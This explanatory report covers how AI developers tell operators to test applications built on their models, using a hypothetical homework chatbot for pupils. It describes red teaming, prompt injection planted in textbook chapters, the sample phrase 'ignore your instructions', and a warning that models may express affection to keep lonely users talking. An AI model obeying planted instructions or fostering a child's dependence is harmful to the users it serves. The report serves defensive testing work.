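# Guidance from AI model developers telling operators to test their own applications

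## Who is asked to test, and in what kinds of document

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta sell access to these models or release them for download, and other businesses use them to build products, including customer-service bots, legal research tools and tutoring apps. In the documents that accompany a model, the developer usually instructs these businesses to test what they build, either as advice or as a term of a contract they have accepted.

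In this report, a *developer* trains the model and offers it to others, an *operator* builds an application on it, and a *user* types into that application. OpenAI and Google often call operators "developers", and in contracts the term is "customers". When Google writes in the safety guide for its Gemini models that "the onus is on developers" to apply the models responsibly, it means operators.

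### From developer to operator to user

In an invented example, a company of six people wants to sell schools a homework-help chatbot for 12- to 15-year-olds. It rents a hosted model, which runs on the model developer's computers, and its software exchanges text with the model through an API (application programming interface). The company writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions such as "give a hint before you give an answer". It also adds a store of textbook chapters, a calculator that the model can call, a filter for unsuitable content and a chat window. The model and these additions together form the configured application, which is the only part pupils use.

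The contracts follow the same chain, although the pupil has signed nothing with the developer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company is the "Customer". It may use the model to power products for its own "Users" and is responsible for all activity under its account. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement is much the same. The customer builds a "Customer Application", offers it to "End Users" and is responsible for what they do with it. So if a 14-year-old pupil gets the chatbot to write something vile, the developer takes that up with the company.

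Whether the company may build the chatbot depends on which developer it picks. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bars operators from using the API in applications that under-18s are likely to access, which rules the project out. Anthropic changed its rules to allow such products, and its *Updating our Usage Policy* gives tutoring as one of the reasons. OpenAI allows them with conditions. Its Services Agreement requires consent from a parent or guardian, and its *Under 18 API Guidance* adds that operators should not process the personal data of children under 13 without first setting up zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store what passes through the API. The chatbot's youngest pupils are 12, so the company would need to set this up first.

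Developers test their models too, but those tests don't replace the company's own, because a model's reply depends on all the text it is given, and the developer has never seen most of the text that the company will supply. A model that refuses to write a pupil's essay when it has no system prompt may write it under one that calls for endless help with schoolwork. A page in the textbook store might contain a stray instruction that the model follows. The filter can block a legitimate biology question about reproduction. Tests of the model alone can't find these faults, because they arise only in the finished chatbot. Such tests are still useful, since a model that is poor at fractions will probably stay poor at fractions in the chatbot.

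An application's risk also depends on its audience and setting. Google's guide points out that an application is less likely to cause harm if a human expert checks its outputs before anyone acts on them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that each application has its own risks, audiences and contexts, and that the people building it are best placed to understand them. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes nearly the same point, because operators control the product's design, its user base and the content that flows through it. Both companies have an interest in saying this, since it shifts work to others, but they are right that operators know their own applications best. The homework company knows its system prompt and its pupils, while the model developer mostly doesn't.

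Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes a "shared responsibility" between Microsoft and customers who build on Azure AI, its cloud platform for AI applications. Microsoft secures the platform. The customer owns the design of the application, including the choice of model, the prompts and the connections to other business systems, and is accountable for the application's safety systems.

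### What counts as testing

An *evaluation* is a repeatable test in which a person or program scores a system's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The homework company might write 300 questions from the school syllabus, run them through the chatbot and count how often it gets the mathematics right and how often it gives a hint first. When the company changes the system prompt, it can run the same questions again and compare the results. Google calls evaluations of safety "safety benchmarking".

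*Red teaming*, or adversarial testing, is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a web page of advice for operators, suggests testing whether the application wanders off topic and whether someone can redirect it by prompt injection, which means inserting text that the model treats as a new instruction. For the chatbot, a tester would play a 13-year-old who wants it to write a whole essay. Google adds a less obvious case, in which an innocent input produces a harmful reply. For example, a pupil might ask how many calories are in a school lunch, for a health class, and the chatbot might offer a crash diet.

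The same guides also cover two practices that are easy to mistake for testing. *Human review* means that a person checks an output before anyone uses it. OpenAI recommends it wherever possible, but a teacher could not approve every reply from a chatbot that answers hundreds of children at once. Anthropic requires it for the high-risk uses listed in its *Usage Policy*. Ordinary homework help is not on that list, but grading an exam that decides admission to a school generally is. *Monitoring* means watching the application through logs, complaints and thumbs-down buttons once people are using it.

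The company can evaluate and red-team its chatbot before the first pupil logs in, and again after every change. Monitoring can start only once pupils are using the chatbot, so any problem it finds has already affected one of them. Human review also takes place after launch, though teachers who mark trial answers before launch are carrying out an evaluation. A developer that asks an operator only for filters and monitoring has therefore not asked it to check how the product behaves before launch.

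### The documents, and what gives them force

Instructions to test appear in several kinds of document. A *safety guide* is a page of advice in the technical documentation and is not binding by itself. A *transparency note* is Microsoft's name for a document that explains how an AI service works, what its limitations are and how customers should deploy it. A *model card* describes a particular model's intended uses, test results and limits. Transparency notes and model cards are not contracts, but they can still matter in a later dispute. For example, an operator whose product fails in a way that the model card described will struggle to claim surprise.

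The *terms of service* are the contract, and they bind the operator because it accepted them. A *usage policy* lists what people may and may not do with the model, as does Microsoft's code of conduct. An *open-model licence* is the developer's conditional permission to use a model that the operator downloads and runs on its own machines. An operator that breaks a condition may lose that permission, but the developer has no account to suspend and usually no logs that would show the breach.

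A usage policy is a web page that becomes binding through *incorporation by reference*, which means that a contract treats a separate document as if it were printed there in full. Suppose the homework company signs up with Anthropic. It accepts the Commercial Terms by agreeing online or simply by starting to use the service. One clause of those terms incorporates the Usage Policy and allows the company and its users to use the service only in compliance with it. The company has therefore promised to follow the whole policy, and Anthropic may suspend its access if the company or one of its pupils breaks that promise.

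Under the Usage Policy, products serving minors "must comply" with guidelines in a support article, but in that article Anthropic (2026) writes that organisations "should" implement a set of safeguards, such as age verification, content filtering, monitoring and educational material. Anthropic's child safety guidance says that it "requires" these safeguards, while the article also calls them recommendations. The passage on enforcement suggests that the duty is real, but that for most of the safeguards Anthropic would first respond to non-compliance by asking the organisation to adopt them. Anthropic says that it will audit organisations periodically and may make this request of one with a high violation rate, which can lose its account if it refuses.

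The list also doesn't include testing before launch. The company could follow the references through three documents without finding an instruction to try the chatbot before pupils use it. The closest provision is in the first document, the Commercial Terms, which make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs are appropriate for its use case.

OpenAI's advice to red-team probably remains a recommendation under its contracts, though the wording is loose enough for a lawyer to argue that it is a duty. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the Usage Policies and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing". Its *Service Terms* require customers to use its APIs "in accordance with the applicable documentation", and the safety guide is part of OpenAI's documentation. But a recommendation incorporated into a contract is still a recommendation, and a company that declines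 it has broken no rule.

The force of a request depends on its verb as well as on the document it appears in. "We recommend" leaves the choice with the operator. For example, OpenAI calls safety identifiers, which are codes that let it trace abuse to a single end user, recommended but "not required". "Must" creates a duty if the operator has accepted the document. The force of "should" depends on its context. In OpenAI's guidance on under-18s, the sentence about the data of children under 13 uses "should not" under the heading of regulatory standards, where it reads like a prohibition. Further down the same page, operators "should" follow some best practices, such as using the newest flagship models, which reads like advice. Under the same page, operators also "must take reasonable steps" to keep content safe and age-appropriate, an obligation that leaves them to decide most of what those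 steps are. OpenAI reserves the right to audit compliance with the whole page.

A fourth wording, "you are responsible for", assigns blame without naming anything operators must do. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), operators "should only lower safety settings if necessary and appropriate", which at least leaned towards caution. The version in force since 23 March 2026 instead makes them responsible for working out which settings are necessary and appropriate.

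Changes like this are routine. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* calls the company's policy "a living document", and Anthropic can amend its Commercial Terms on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in a copy printed that November, barred automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas such as education without human review. OpenAI's current policy replaces "decisions" with "actions", which OpenAI extends to transactions and submissions. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* lists clarified protections for children and teenagers among the latest changes. Anthropic's current policy may not be in force yet, since ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, gives its effective date as 12 November 2026. Any description of these texts therefore applies to one dated copy, and an operator needs to check the live page.

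### Six questions to ask of an instruction

"Test your application" can mean an afternoon of typing or a month of work. To see how specific an instruction is, it helps to ask whether it says what to test, how much to test, what counts as passing, when to test again, what record to keep, and who to show it to. Here are those six questions applied to an invented sentence of guidance: "Before launch, you should try your application on at least 200 questions typical of your users, and keep the results."

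| Question | What the sentence gives | What the homework company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What to test? | The application, on typical questions | Whether to include the pupil who wants the essay written, or the one who mentions self-harm |
| How much? | At least 200 questions | Whether to ask each question more than once, since replies vary |
| What counts as passing? | Nothing | How many wrong answers are too many |
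| When to test again? | Nothing | Whether a new system prompt or model version calls for a fresh run |
| What record to keep? | "The results" | Whether that means scores or full transcripts, and for how long |
| To whom to show it? | Nothing | Whether a school or the developer may ask to see it |

The sentence answers one question clearly, two partially and three not at all. The company could test the chatbot on 200 questions, find that it got 90 wrong, save the results and launch it anyway, and still comply with the sentence.

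The measure does not capture how strongly a document asks for testing, so replacing "should" with "must" would not change any row of the table. It also does not capture whether the testing would be any good, since 200 easy sums would satisfy the sentence as well as 200 hard ones.

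## Testing advice in the safety guides of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI and Anthropic discuss harm on their safety pages but give little advice there on how to test for it. Their evaluation pages, which engineers would use to check whether a prompt works, contain the methods and nearly all the numbers, though mostly for testing quality. Google puts its detailed testing advice in its safety pages. None of the three companies sets a number of tests that every operator should run or a failure rate that should stop a launch.

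### OpenAI

OpenAI's safety best practices include four sentences of advice on red-teaming. OpenAI recommends testing the product on "a representative set" of inputs and on inputs from someone trying to break it. It gives two sample questions, one about wandering off topic and one about prompt injection.

For the homework company, the representative set would be mostly questions about fractions, photosynthesis and essay plans, in roughly the proportions that pupils ask them. A tester would supply the attacks by playing a pupil who wants the whole essay written. In this passage, OpenAI outlines what to test but doesn't say how many conversations to run, how many failures are too many, when to repeat the tests, what to record or who should read the record.

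Lower on the page, in a section on the limitations of models, OpenAI tells operators to consider whether the model is fit for their purpose, look for inputs on which it performs worse, and think about who their customers are. A tutoring company with pupils aged 12 to 15, for example, would want to know whether the hints get worse when a question is full of spelling mistakes. This tests quality more than safety, but the two are hard to separate in a tutoring product because teaching a child the wrong method is probably the most common harm it can do.

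OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a short page, adds that operators should test before deployment. It points them to Promptfoo, an open-source program that helps them generate attacks, run those attacks against an application and inspect the results.

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it was acquiring the company, subject to the usual closing conditions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) confirmed the deal the same day but did not give a price. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the company's testing tool open source and continue supporting other companies' models. That promise matters to operators who build on those models, because a competitor of their supplier would own their testing tool. Anyone can still check which attacks the tool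 runs, because its code is open.

OpenAI also offers enterprise customers OpenAI Red Teaming, a managed service with more support for coordination, review and reporting. A company of six would presumably use the open-source version. When OpenAI announced the purchase, it wrote that enterprises need to "maintain clear records" for oversight and accountability, and that the technology would help them document their testing. Its safety guide doesn't advise operators to keep records of their tests.

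OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* describes the fullest method. An operator defines an objective, collects a dataset, chooses metrics, runs the evaluation and compares results, and then keeps evaluating. OpenAI warns against "vibe-based evals", which means relying on an impression that the application works, and against writing no tests until the product has shipped.

OpenAI sets numerical targets in two worked examples. In the first, a team tests an application that summarises transcripts, using 1,000 examples set aside for the test. The summaries must reach 80% on a measure of coherence and 0.40 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. The second application answers questions from a store of documents, so it is fairly similar to the chatbot and its textbook chapters. Users should rate at least 70% of its answers positively.

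All of these pass marks are for quality. OpenAI also tells operators to include adversarial cases in the test data, and it lists jailbreak attempts (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) among the cases to write tests for. A careful reader could therefore apply the whole method to safety, but would first have to find the page and then choose the safety metric and pass mark alone.

### Anthropic

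The help article that best fits the homework company's situation is Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* (Claude is Anthropic's family of models). Anthropic writes that "safety is a shared responsibility", admits that its own features are not failsafe and describes committed partners as a second line of defence. It recommends that operators use Claude to filter content, tell users of outward-facing products that they are dealing with an AI system, and have a qualified professional review sensitive material before consumers see it. It doesn't recommend testing the product, which is an odd gap in advice for people about to launch one.

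Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* groups its suggestions into basic, intermediate, advanced and comprehensive safeguards. Basic safeguards include storing an identifier with each request, asking customers to open an account, and warning or suspending people who repeatedly break the rules. At the intermediate level, an operator can limit users to a fixed set of prompts or to material it already holds, or switch on extra filters from Anthropic. The comprehensive tier adds human review of prompts that a filter has marked as harmful.

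These measures restrict an application or catch misuse by its users, but none tests the application before launch. The closest is Anthropic's suggestion that customers who use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, store prompts and replies "for your own evaluation". If those prompts come from live users, the evaluation starts too late to prevent any harm from those exchanges.

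Anthropic's developer documentation tells operators to test their applications' safety against one kind of attack before launch. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes attacks by users from attacks through outside material, which it calls indirect prompt injection. A pupil who types "ignore your instructions" is a hostile user. If a web page or textbook chapter contains a hidden instruction, the attack comes from the material, and the pupil who triggers it may be innocent.

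Anthropic's last piece of advice on hostile material is that operators should red-team their own agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. Before deploying an agent, the operator should feed it documents, emails and tool results containing injected instructions, and confirm that Claude ignores them and that the operator's own checks catch any that it doesn't. Implicitly, the agent passes only if every planted instruction fails. For hostile users, Anthropic suggests filters, input checks, a firmer system prompt and sanctions for repeat offenders, but it doesn't suggest a test.

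The homework company would therefore learn from this page to test how its product handles a stray instruction planted in a textbook chapter, but not to have someone play a 13-year-old with an essay due the next day, which is by far the likelier attack on this product.

Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* comes closest to providing the answers that the safety articles lack. It is the only testing guide from the three companies that gives a safety criterion with both a sample size and a pass mark. It says that success criteria should be specific, measurable, achievable and relevant, and that even hazy topics like safety can be quantified. It gives "safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion, and suggests instead that a content filter should flag less than 0.1% of outputs for toxicity in 10,000 trials.

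The 0.1% figure is an example, not a standard. In another example on the same page, Anthropic asks for 99.5% non-toxic outputs on a test set of 10,000 posts, which allows 50 toxic outputs, while the 0.1% criterion allows at most nine. The homework company could cite either. The choice of metric matters at least as much, because a toxicity filter checks for vile language and would pass a chatbot that politely recommends a crash diet to a 13-year-old.

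An operator can follow the advice and still get a misleading score from one of the sample tests. The test sends 500 simulated patient queries to a medical assistant to see whether the replies reveal personal health information. Only some of the queries contain such information, and the sample code counts the rest as passes without checking the replies. If 100 queries contained private details and the assistant leaked the details from every one, the "privacy preservation score" would still be 80%. An operator that copies the code can avoid this by counting only the queries that contain personal health information.

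Most of this work happens during development, so in practice it comes before launch. But Anthropic's page lists safety as one of many criteria that "might be important", alongside tone, speed and price, and does not make it a condition of launch.

### Google

In its guidance for the Gemini API, Google advises operators to understand their application's safety risks, consider adjustments to reduce them, do safety testing "appropriate to your use case", and then collect feedback and monitor use. Google also advises them to keep adjusting and testing until the application performs well enough for its purpose.

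The amount of testing needed depends on the product. Google compares a haiku generator with a tool that helps law firms draft contracts. The legal tool can do more damage, but a wider range of people may use the haiku generator, so it may face more attacks and strange inputs and still need a lot of testing. The homework chatbot raises both concerns, because its users are children and there are a lot of them.

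To benchmark safety, an operator first chooses measures of how its application could be unsafe in normal use. Google calls it good practice to set the minimum acceptable level before running the test. This is sensible, because a team that has already seen its score will find reasons to accept it. Google also says that off-the-shelf datasets probably won't be enough, and that an operator may want to look at the worst results instead of the average. A chatbot could average 98% overall but do badly on questions about food and weight.

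A benchmark dataset should resemble what users will type, while adversarial testing uses the inputs most likely to make the application fail. Google's only guidance on quantity is that more testing gives an operator a better chance of finding problems, particularly rare ones. Google also suggests using another language model to write the attacks, which would help a company that can't spare a person for a month.

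Google Cloud, the division that sells Gemini to larger businesses, gives much the same list of steps. It also discloses that most of Google's benchmarks, including all of its fairness evaluations, are in English, and that the safety classifiers don't run when an input or output exceeds the model's length limit. Google Cloud doesn't tell operators to test for these gaps, but if some pupils write in Spanish or paste in entire chapters, those inputs are good places to start.

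Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* describes the most detailed procedure from any of the three companies. The procedure has four stages, which the homework company could follow like this.

The company first writes down what the chatbot must never do, such as write a finished essay, give dieting advice, describe methods of self-harm or mock a pupil. Google advises covering each rule in common and rare situations, with tests that vary in wording, length and topic.

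Next, the company finds or creates test data. Existing datasets can supply a baseline. To fill the gaps, Google suggests writing "dozens of examples per category" by hand and then using software to produce variations. With four rules and 40 examples for each, that is 160 handwritten prompts. The safety filters will probably catch the most obvious prompts, so Google advises creative phrasing and questions that look harmless. A tester might ask how boxers lose weight before a weigh-in instead of asking outright for a crash diet. The company then checks for duplicates and for rules that few examples cover.

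The third stage is to run the prompts and label the replies. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can do some of the labeling, but Google considers human checks critical where the category is loosely defined and the classifier's confidence is low. Raters also disagree, so they need written guidelines. For example, two teachers could differ on whether a paragraph-by-paragraph outline with topic sentences counts as a finished essay.

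Finally, the company writes a report with safety rates and examples of serious failures, and uses it to improve the filters and the prompt. Google adds that reports help in communicating with "stakeholders and decision makers", but it leaves them to decide what rate should make them delay the launch.

Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, part of its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, is more demanding and less suited to a small operator. It calls for evaluations during development, assurance evaluations by a group outside the development team, red teaming by specialists and external evaluations by independent experts. Much of this assumes a company that trains or adapts a model. A six-person operator that rents a model has no outside group to run assurance evaluations unless it pays for one.

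Parts of the toolkit still apply. Google tells teams to build their own test set as well as using public benchmarks, and to cover every content policy for each use of the product. Google also warns that capable models can score close to 99% on public benchmarks, which leaves little to measure. The page was last updated in November 2024, so the problem has probably grown since.

### The answers side by side

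The table takes the fullest answer from each company's pages on testing, whether the page is about safety or quality.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to test? | Typical use, attempts to break the product, jailbreaks | Real tasks and edge cases, plus planted instructions for agents | Every content policy in every use, with open and disguised attacks |
| How much? | No number for safety; 1,000 in an example about summaries | No rule; 10,000 trials in an example about toxicity | Dozens of handwritten examples per category, then variations |
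| What counts as passing? | The operator decides; sample marks for quality only | The operator decides; one sample mark is under 0.1% flagged | The operator decides, before testing; no sample marks |
| When to test again? | On every change | No instruction | After each adjustment, until performance is good enough |
| What record to keep? | Logs, as a source of new test cases | No instruction | A report with safety rates and examples of failures |
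| To whom to show it? | Nobody named | Nobody named | Stakeholders and decision makers |

The companies also disagree on who should mark the answers. Google calls rigorous manual evaluation essential. Anthropic describes human grading as slow and expensive and advises operators to avoid it if possible, because it considers many automatically marked questions better than a few carefully marked by people. OpenAI takes a middle position, advising that people check whether the automatic scores agree with their own.

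The gap is smaller in practice than it looks, because Anthropic also wants operators to confirm that a model marks reliably before they use it at scale. For the homework company, this probably means having a teacher and a model mark the same first hundred replies, then comparing the results. A program can check a sum without help, but deciding whether a "hint" has given away the answer takes judgement, so somebody who knows the subject has to establish that the automatic marker does this correctly.

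### When the model changes

An operator can request a dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, until OpenAI retires it, or use a name that points to the latest release. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, one such name, chat-latest, received a new underlying model on 24 November 2026 and will continue to receive new ones regularly. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for live products instead. If the homework company had built its chatbot on chat-latest, the chatbot could start giving away answers after a model update, even if the company had changed nothing.

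Dated versions only postpone the problem, because OpenAI eventually withdraws them. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told users of gpt-5-2025-08-07 that it would withdraw the model on 11 December, about 16 months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI says the notice is partly to let customers "test application behavior" on the replacement.

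OpenAI gives the clearest advice on retesting. In its guide to running evaluations, it calls them essential "especially when upgrading or trying new models", and it says elsewhere to run them on every change. The homework company would therefore test both the old and new models with its 300 syllabus questions and its collection of attacks. If the old model gives a hint first in 96% of cases and the new one in 81%, the company knows what to fix in the system prompt and has six months to do it.

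OpenAI is also withdrawing the platform many operators used for such tests. Under the timetable in its deprecation notice, existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October 2026, and the platform is scheduled to shut down on 30 November, 11 days before the old GPT-5 is withdrawn. OpenAI has published instructions for moving to Promptfoo, where operators keep the tests in their own file. This is arguably better because the tests no longer depend on a service that a developer can switch off. But an operator that missed the notice could lose its tests just before it needs them.

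Anthropic's launch article, evaluation page and page on prompt injection contain no instruction to test again when the model changes. Anthropic comes closest when it lists comparison with "a baseline model or earlier version" as one way to measure performance. Google tells operators to keep testing as they adjust their own application, but its safety guidance doesn't cover changes that Google makes to the model. An operator could reasonably infer from either company's advice that it should test again after such a change, but it would first have to notice the change.

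### How many conversations are enough

The homework company has to choose its own number of test conversations because none is prescribed. Suppose it runs 200, and a teacher who reads them all finds no failures. Suppose also that the conversations are independent and a fair sample of what pupils will type.

If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, one conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and all 200 go well with probability (1 − *p*)^200. The company wants the highest *p* that it can't yet rule out. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.015, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. Statisticians often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which approximates the bound after *n* clean trials as 3/*n*, or 3/200 here.

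At 10,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of 1.5% would mean 150 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. A chatbot that fails once in every 200 conversations, or 50 times a day, would have about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in the 200 test conversations.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed per day at 10,000 conversations |
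|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

By this measure, Anthropic's sample criterion, which permits at most nine flags in 10,000 trials, is better than most operators would guess. With no flags, the upper bound on failures would fall to three a day. With nine, it is about 0.16%, or 16 a day, so an application that passes might still have a true failure rate above the 0.1% limit. Few teachers will read 10,000 conversations, so automatic marking is more practical, but a marker that misses half the failures doubles the bound.

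Asking twenty questions ten times each does not produce 200 independent conversations. Repetition is still useful because replies vary from run to run, and Anthropic builds its method for evaluating agents around repeated attempts at a task. But the ten repeats mostly show how consistently the chatbot answers those twenty questions, and pupils will ask thousands of others.

Getting a fair sample is even harder. OpenAI and Google suggest product logs as one source of test data, but a company that hasn't launched has none, so its "representative" set is a guess at what children will ask. A trial with one school, preferably with a teacher in the room, would supply real conversations but would also expose some pupils to an unproven chatbot.

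Even a perfectly representative sample of 200 conversations tends to miss rare subjects. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on self-harm, there is about an 82% chance that the sample contains none. At 10,000 conversations a day, about ten pupils would raise it on the first day. The company therefore has to add adversarial tests written specifically for rare subjects.

The calculation doesn't apply to adversarial prompts, because the tester picks them for being likely to cause failure. If 20 out of 200 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 10% of pupils' conversations will go wrong, since most pupils aren't attacking anything. If none of the 200 succeeds, the company still can't conclude that the next attack has a 1.5% chance of working, because the next attacker isn't drawing from the tester's list. A bored 14-year-old will keep changing the phrasing after each failure, then share whatever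 works with the rest of the class.

A chatbot that withstands 200 attacks may still be unsafe for ordinary pupils, because it may also fail on ordinary questions that have nothing to do with attacks. For example, it may resist every trick for extracting an essay but explain long division badly, or give a frightening answer to a sincere question about a lump.

The bound would apply to attacks if the company drew 200 at random from a fixed collection of, say, 5,000, but only to the failure rate on that collection. For adversarial tests, the list of failures is more useful than the percentage, because the company can fix each fault and rerun the prompt that exposed it whenever the company changes the chatbot or the developer changes the model.

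## Testing advice in Microsoft's transparency notes and Meta's model documentation

A transparency note or model card covers a particular model or service, so the developer can name a weakness it has found and tell operators to check their applications for it. This gives operators a better idea of what to test than a general safety guide does. But they have to find the relevant warning in a long document, and look again whenever they change models.

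Microsoft publishes long notes for its Azure services, plus separate guides on how to test. Meta's advice is much shorter, although many of its operators have more to test because they download the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model themselves.

### What Microsoft tells Azure customers to evaluate

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service, which adds Microsoft's own content filters and abuse detection. In the service's transparency note, Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 is more likely than earlier versions to produce explicit content, and to produce harmful content when summarising. It recommends that customers evaluate their content filter setting "on production systems before launching" and monitor the application afterwards. A production system is the live set-up, and its filter settings may differ from those in the copy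 that engineers work on.

If the homework chatbot ran on GPT-5.4 and summarised textbook chapters, this warning would be more useful to the company than most general advice. A tester could ask for summaries of chapters on war and slavery, check whether any summary is more graphic than its chapter, and check that the filter doesn't block ordinary history lessons.

Other warnings depend on how the customer uses the model. GPT-4.1 accepts up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in one request, and Microsoft says its behaviour and risks may differ at that length. Customers who use long inputs should "thoroughly evaluate and test" their applications and allow for the extra work. Customers should evaluate the Computer Use model, which operates a keyboard and mouse, only in an isolated environment with no sensitive data or passwords, because the test itself could do damage.

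Newer models are also more likely to answer sensitive questions in a way that tries to reduce harm, where an older model would refuse. Microsoft says that customers may need to adjust their filters accordingly. The change also affects how test answers are marked. If the homework company counts only refusals as passes, it will fail a chatbot that responds kindly when a pupil mentions self-harm and tells the pupil whom to call.

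Microsoft gives its fullest testing advice for *fine-tuned* models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples. It advises the customer to test the new model on a variety of inputs, compare it with the original, and measure accuracy, reliability and fairness. The comparison matters because fine-tuning can narrow a model's abilities. In Microsoft's example, a model trained only on sports data struggles with other topics. If the homework company fine-tuned a model on a thousand algebra hints, it would need to check that the chatbot could still explain photosynthesis. The company should also check whether the model repeats its training data, which might include pupils' names.

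An operator could easily pick the wrong tool for safety testing. Azure OpenAI Evaluation offers nine kinds of test, including factual accuracy and correct formatting, but Microsoft says the tool has no risk and safety metrics for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content. A chatbot could therefore do well on these tests and still be unsafe for a 12-year-old.

### The automated safety test

Microsoft sells a separate tool for risk and safety evaluations in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In the tool's transparency note, Microsoft writes that customers "should conduct their own risk and safety evaluations" whether or not Azure sells the model directly. Microsoft has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly, but not the others on the platform, which include Anthropic's Claude models and open models from the sharing site Hugging Face.

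The operator gives the tool the address of its application. A version of GPT-4o attacks the application to generate test data, and a second GPT-4o labels the risk in each reply as very low, low, medium or high and gives a reason. The result is a *defect rate*, the percentage of test cases above a chosen severity level.

The choice of level can change the defect rate a lot. Suppose the tool labels 500 of the chatbot's replies and finds 480 very low, 14 low, 4 medium and 2 high. If the company counts medium and high as defects, the rate is 6 in 500, or 1.2%. If it counts low as well, the rate is 20 in 500, or 4%. Microsoft suggests adjusting the threshold for fields that treat some content more sensitively, which surely includes products for children, but it doesn't say what rate is acceptable.

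The tool works best in English and covers only some subjects. Its self-harm tests cover eating disorders, which is useful for a chatbot that might recommend a crash diet. Its hate tests don't cover disability, sexuality or religion, so the homework company would need its own tests for a pupil asking for help mocking a classmate's headscarf.

Microsoft compared the automatic labels with human ones on a severity scale from 0 to 7, using 500 English texts for each risk. It measured how often the labels matched exactly, within one level and within two. Agreement was high on all three measures for self-harm and sexual content, and lower for violence and hate, partly because the human and automatic labellers used different guidelines. Microsoft doesn't give the percentages, which makes the looser measures hard to interpret, since two labellers picking numbers at random would be within two levels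 of each other 53% of the time.

Each text was also a single exchange, whereas a determined pupil may keep pressing the chatbot for twenty messages. Microsoft tells customers to have people with relevant expertise review the results, and says it did not design the tool to replace manual red teaming.

### Microsoft's red-teaming procedure

Microsoft red-teams the models on Azure OpenAI and puts filters around them. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* tells customers to red-team as well, because "the context of each LLM application will be unique". Customers are looking for gaps that matter in their own products. For example, a filter might reasonably allow a chatbot to discuss fasting with an adult, but a homework company wouldn't want its chatbot to discuss it with a 13-year-old.

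The first step is to choose testers. Microsoft recommends a mix of backgrounds and expertise, including specialists in the product's field, people who think like attackers, and ordinary users who had no part in building the product. The homework company could ask a teacher, a friend who works in computer security and two parents who have never seen the chatbot.

The company then assigns each tester specific harms to look for and decides whether to swap assignments between rounds. Swapping brings in new ideas, but testers need time to learn their new task. They also need written instructions covering the purpose of the round, how to reach the product, what to look for, how long to spend and how to record what they find.

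Microsoft suggests testing at two levels. Testers can first try the model and its safety system directly through the API, then the finished application through its user interface. They should also test with and without the operator's own safeguards. For example, an operator's system prompt might tell a chatbot not to write essays. If the chatbot still refuses to write them after the operator removes that rule, the rule had little effect. If it writes them in both cases, the rule isn't working at all.

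In the first round, testers explore freely and note anything that troubles them, and the company turns their notes into a list of harms with definitions and examples. Testers use the list to guide later rounds and keep adding to it. The company decides which harms to pursue first based on how severe they are and where they are likely to come up.

For each finding, Microsoft suggests recording the date, the input, the output and an identifier for reproducing the exchange. It considers a shared spreadsheet the simplest method, partly because testers can borrow ideas from each other. After each round, the company sends the people responsible a short report with the main problems, a link to the raw data and the plan for the next round.

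Microsoft wants customers to start measuring systematically only after that, because a company can't measure a harm that it hasn't thought of. On the first day, the homework company would probably measure how often its chatbot writes whole essays. It might overlook another risk in Microsoft's transparency note, which warns that GPT-5 models may express affection and encourage users to keep talking. A parent playing a lonely pupil might discover that the chatbot promises to always be there. The company can then write a hundred messages as lonely pupils might and count how often the chatbot makes that promise.

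Counting how often the problem occurs is necessary because one alarming transcript doesn't show how common it is. Microsoft asks customers to explain this in their reports, so that readers don't take a single example as a measure of frequency.

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* explains how to measure harms. For each harm on the list, the customer writes many varied inputs that are likely to cause it, runs them and saves the outputs. The customer then scores the outputs against written definitions of what counts as harmful and how severe it is. People first score a small set of examples, and they keep checking it until the harm stops appearing. The customer can then automate the work and run it on a larger scale.

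"Until the harm stops appearing" is the closest this guidance comes to a pass mark. It allows no failures, but a small enough test set makes it easy to meet. Microsoft also tells customers to repeat the measurements after adding safeguards and periodically after that, release the product to a limited group first, and make sure they can withdraw it quickly.

Microsoft bases these recommendations on the standard its own engineering teams have to follow. For customers they are only recommendations, and Microsoft says they may be unnecessary in some situations and insufficient in others. So an operator that follows all of them still can't claim that Microsoft considers its testing adequate.

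### Meta's guides for Llama

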